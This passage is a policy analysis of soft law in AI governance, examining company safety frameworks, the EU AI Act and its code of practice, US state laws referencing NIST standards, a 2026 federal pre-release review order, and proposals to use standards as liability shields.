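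Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These scores are less bad than they sound, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are deliberately ambitious. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored only 54%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores are for documents, so they can't be compared with the 53% for the White House commitments.

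The details are more informative for Soft Law 2.0. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks lacked what the Arizona team calls the roles and levers needed to carry them out. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which would make it hard for the Federal Trade Commission to show that a company had broken its promise. Companies did not always keep clearer promises either. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results.

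Newer soft law in the United States has the same weakness. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their most advanced models to the government for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Liu observes that, officially, only reputation and public scrutiny can push companies to comply.

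## Where the authors place soft law beside binding statute

Marchant and Gutierrez both saw limits to governing AI through voluntary programs alone. In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, Marchant called soft and hard law "both essential" and expected the United States to have many regulatory programs within 15 years. Gutierrez and colleagues wrote the same year that using only soft law "is not the answer to every governance problem".

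The authors thought soft law could precede, complement or replace a statute. Guidelines for driverless cars, for example, may precede binding rules, while a technical standard complements a statute by supplying detail that legislators left out. They were less clear about what "replace" meant, and seem to have had different things in mind.

Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that soft law can substitute for hard law "that is not there" because hard law is so difficult to pass. Marchant went further in his September 2021 article for the Carnegie Council, arguing that governments often enact hard law prematurely, before people understand a technology or agree on what to do about it. He adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. On his view, soft law might be the better choice even when a legislature is ready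 to act, whereas on Gutierrez's it should then give way. Marchant's doubts about hard law came partly from ten years as a regulatory lawyer, when he saw programs that kept out small firms, were widely disobeyed or regulated things that no longer existed.

He also concluded from the slow progress on nanotechnology law that waiting for legislators was neither reasonable nor responsible. That is a good argument against waiting but a weaker one for replacing legislation with soft law, because the federal agencies had planned to use soft law alongside existing rules. The need for soft law in AI similarly depends on how much existing law already covers.

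### The regulatory gaps study

Gutierrez had studied that question for the United States. He screened 5,240 academic articles, kept 241 and found in them 50 existing or future "regulatory gaps", cases where AI outruns the law's ability to govern some behaviour. Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, his summary of the study, divides them into four kinds:

| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
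|---|---|---|
| Novelty: AI creates behaviour that needs its own response | 12% | Randomised trials are a poor way to test a diagnostic algorithm that keeps learning |
| Obsolescence: AI makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | 20% | California's compulsory insurance discount for safe drivers loses its purpose if the car does the driving |
| Targeting: a rule covers too much or too little | 26% | Colorado's drunk-driving law may apply to someone whose fully autonomous car is taking them home |
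| Uncertainty: nobody is sure how to classify the technology | 42% | Scholars and officials disagree about whether the US military already has autonomous weapons |

The last three kinds make up the 88% that Gutierrez said needed only clarification or amendment. The boundary is blurry. An obsolete rule may need replacing rather than amending, while Gutierrez thought the Food and Drug Administration could handle the diagnostic algorithm by adapting its standards. He concluded that existing American policy was fairly well suited to AI but warned that future applications might change this.

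The percentages don't measure how serious each gap is, because an insurance discount counts as much as a weapon. The newest articles date from February 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT, so the 88% provides little evidence about general-purpose models. For the technology of the time, the study supports using soft law to complement statute more than to replace it. Uncertainty was the largest category, and an agency can often reduce it by publishing guidance on how it interprets existing law.

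### Europe: a statute that depends on voluntary documents

In 2021, the authors predicted that soft law would be "the dominant form of artificial intelligence (AI) governance for the foreseeable future", a line that Hadfield and Clark (2026) quote in *Regulatory Markets*. Marchant told the Carnegie Council the same year that the United States would not have a comprehensive AI statute any time soon. He thought the European Union's proposed law would take two or three years to become binding and would incorporate a lot of soft law.

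He was roughly right about Europe's timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU enacted it in 2024, with its requirements set to apply in stages. Most requirements for high-risk systems were originally set to apply in August 2026, but the policy analyst Anton Leicht has since described the Act's implementation as repeatedly delayed.

Marchant was more clearly right that the law would rely on soft law. He had pointed to codes of conduct for lower-risk uses, and the final Act encourages them. But voluntary documents matter even more for the most advanced models. If a company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The company must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't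 specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of this detail. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, and the authorities presume that a company that follows one meets the duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards are still voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show that its method is adequate.

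A code of practice serves in place of the standards until they are ready. The EU's AI Office led months of consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups, and published the code in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign it.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, write that companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of compliance. This is closer to the Act's wording than Hadfield and Clark's reading, in which following the code shows presumptive compliance. Schwab and colleagues add that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The code's detailed methods therefore apply only to companies that signed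 it, while the Act's duties apply to every company with such a model.

Work on standards for the Act began in May 2023, a year before the Act passed, but no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed by the end of July 2026. The legislature finished before the soft law was ready, the reverse of the usual pacing problem. Soft law is quick when one organisation can publish what it likes, but it can be much slower when many parties have to agree on text that will carry legal weight.

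The Act also weakens Marchant's claim that national borders confine hard law, because it applies to any AI system sold or used in the EU, wherever the developer is. Its effect on products elsewhere is less certain. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. Safety measures built into the model are more likely to spread, because building a separate model for each market is expensive.

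### The United States: state laws and a "voluntary" federal framework

Marchant's forecast for the United States has held so far, as Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. An executive order of October 2023 did require companies training the largest models to notify the government and share safety test results, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, outlasted the order.

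The states have moved faster, and several refer to voluntary standards in their laws. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, compares five:

| State | How the law uses voluntary standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | Gives companies a legal defence if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one |
| Colorado (original act) | Required companies using AI to run a risk program aligned with such a framework, and also offered a defence |
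| California | Makes developers of frontier models disclose whether and how far they incorporate standards |
| New York | Makes developers disclose how they "handle" incorporating standards |
| Montana | Requires those using AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk framework that considers standards |

Colorado's position has been less settled, because a state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards. Most of these laws stop short of making frameworks such as NIST's "de facto legal requirements", which Fryc thinks they are becoming. A Texas company that ignores NIST loses a possible defence but breaks no rule, and California's law requires disclosure. Still, soft law fed into hard law much as the authors expected, with legislators borrowing a document that already existed.

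Federal policy is harder to classify. The June 2026 executive order on reviewing advanced models before release is voluntary, and Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, asked whether it would become a foundation for statutes or remain voluntary. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice.

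The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so the framework is probably still soft law by the authors' definition. Their theory also explains why companies might cooperate, because it treats governments' threats of hard law as a reason to comply with voluntary guidelines. But the authors were mostly thinking of future legislation, and here the government used a power it already had. This is a serious problem for the idea of soft law as a replacement for statute, because officials can put heavy pressure on a company without Congress ever having decided which models are too dangerous to release.

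### Was soft law still dominant in 2026?

Schwab and colleagues provide some evidence on the boldest forecast. They studied 20 "AI middle powers", places that host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence over how people use them. The sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and outside experts checked the results. The researchers looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing on a subject.

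Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered all four subjects without any binding law. Chile and Nigeria had only proposals, and South Africa had no qualifying provisions. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models, although South Korea had binding duties on risk assessment.

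The other 78% was not all soft law, since it includes unpassed bills. The researchers also left out companies' voluntary commitments, which the Arizona team would have counted, and they did not choose the sample to represent the world. Counting whole documents gives a similar share of hard law, about 20 of the 101. So the forecast has held up reasonably well by number of documents, at least in these places.

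The forecast that soft law would be "dominant" has held up less well when judged by legal consequence. The word was risky because the forecast was based on a count of programs, and a single enforceable duty can matter more to a developer than dozens of strategies. The study leaves out both the United States and China, but the leading American developers have binding duties if they offer their models in Europe, and China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023.

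### Who should write the rules

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that governments are leaving political choices to private standards bodies, which voters can't hold to account. They call this a "democratic deficit" and find it in Europe's binding approach as well as America's voluntary one, so the number of binding laws doesn't capture it.

Standards bodies began with matters such as screw threads and steel rails. Steam boilers were more dangerous, but engineers could settle the details because everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. People don't agree like this about fairness. An international report on bias in AI offers statistical measures of fairness, while courts decide discrimination cases using legislation, earlier cases and argument about the facts. Choosing one measure means taking a side in a political dispute, and Hadfield and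 Clark don't think engineers should make that choice for everyone else.

Hadfield and Clark also argue that the standards often fail to provide the technical detail that was the reason for delegating. Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may travel along a doll's fabric. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that many firms now use, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the company to decide what is fair enough. More specific rules are possible. A Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that this requirement's effect on the quality and cost of the models is unknown.

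Marchant had heard a version of the democratic objection from Europeans. He replied that soft law is more than industry self-regulation and that Europe itself used a lot of it. The large government share in the database supports his first point. He admitted that it matters who takes part in a standards body's meetings, but said access was improving. Non-members could join the IEEE group he chaired, and online meetings had made it cheaper for academics, charities and people from developing countries to participate.

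Hadfield and Clark would not accept this answer, because they think the problem would remain even if the committees were perfectly open. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) offers a better defence of the authors' position, arguing that voluntary standards from open processes are the most promising "second-best" approach where ideal governance is out of reach. That argument is persuasive when the alternative is no rule, but much less so once a legislature has decided to act, since the legislature could settle the political question itself and leave only the measurement to engineers.

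Hadfield and Clark propose a similar division. In their "regulatory markets", a government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete on methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the outcomes. Private experts would still do much of the work, so the disagreement with Marchant is mainly about who sets the goals and whether companies can opt out.

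Another worry is that organisations will keep publishing principles that never lead to law. The title of legal scholar Ryan Calo's essay, "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law", fits that worry. The essay appeared in the authors' own collection, Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Texas defence and the EU's use of standards show that soft law can lead to statute, but most of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found had not become binding.

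### Standards as liability shields

In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, Jordan Buckwald and Marchant have since proposed a way for American states to give voluntary standards more force. The proposal responds to a dilemma in which the federal government isn't regulating AI and threatens states that do, while a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. States would protect AI systems from liability if the systems conformed to recognised, comprehensive risk management standards. A company could ignore the standards, but would then give up the protection.

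One objection is that this weakens deterrence. Suppose a standard requires ten safety tests, and an eleventh would prevent some injuries at a modest cost. A company that may have to pay for those injuries has a financial reason to run the eleventh test. With a complete shield, the test would cost it money and save it nothing in damages. The problem is worse if the standard resembles ISO/IEC 42001, because a company could earn protection by following a process whose goals it had largely chosen itself.

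In an article on autonomous vehicles, Marchant (2025) argued that following a recognised standard should give manufacturers only partial protection from liability. Following the standard would count as evidence that a manufacturer took reasonable care, and ignoring it would count as evidence that it didn't. Either side could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the standard was out of date or that the manufacturer had used a better method. A manufacturer that complied would have some reason to do more testing than the standard requires, since a jury could still find it negligent.

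Ronen Avraham, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thinks full immunity would be more worrying if given to large car makers, because they can influence the standards they are supposed to meet. He had earlier proposed immunity for doctors who follow expert guidelines, but under a scheme that would make the guideline writers liable for bad guidance. Marchant proposes no such check on standards bodies. To counter industry capture, he says courts should give a standard less weight if the process behind it was poor, which would require judges and juries to examine how a technical committee reached its decisions.

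Marchant favors stronger protection from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish especially bad conduct. He thinks compliance should almost always rule them out. Some American courts have been stricter. Fryc cites cases in which following industry standards did not protect a manufacturer that had resisted a safer design on economic grounds, or had known about a remaining danger and failed to warn people. If compliance ruled out punitive damages in such cases, it would protect companies where deterrence matters most.

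State legislators have shown interest in the general idea. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems according to industry best practice. Developers would also have to give the state attorney general information about training data, foreseeable risks and the results of adversarial testing. These conditions are more demanding than a promise to follow a framework, and they would leave a record officials could check.

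Federal policy could make such a bargain less attractive. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), the administration wants to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. The law firm reads this as a liability shield that may not cover malfunctions of the model itself. If Congress gave developers this protection without requiring them to meet a standard, states would have less to offer them in return for compliance.
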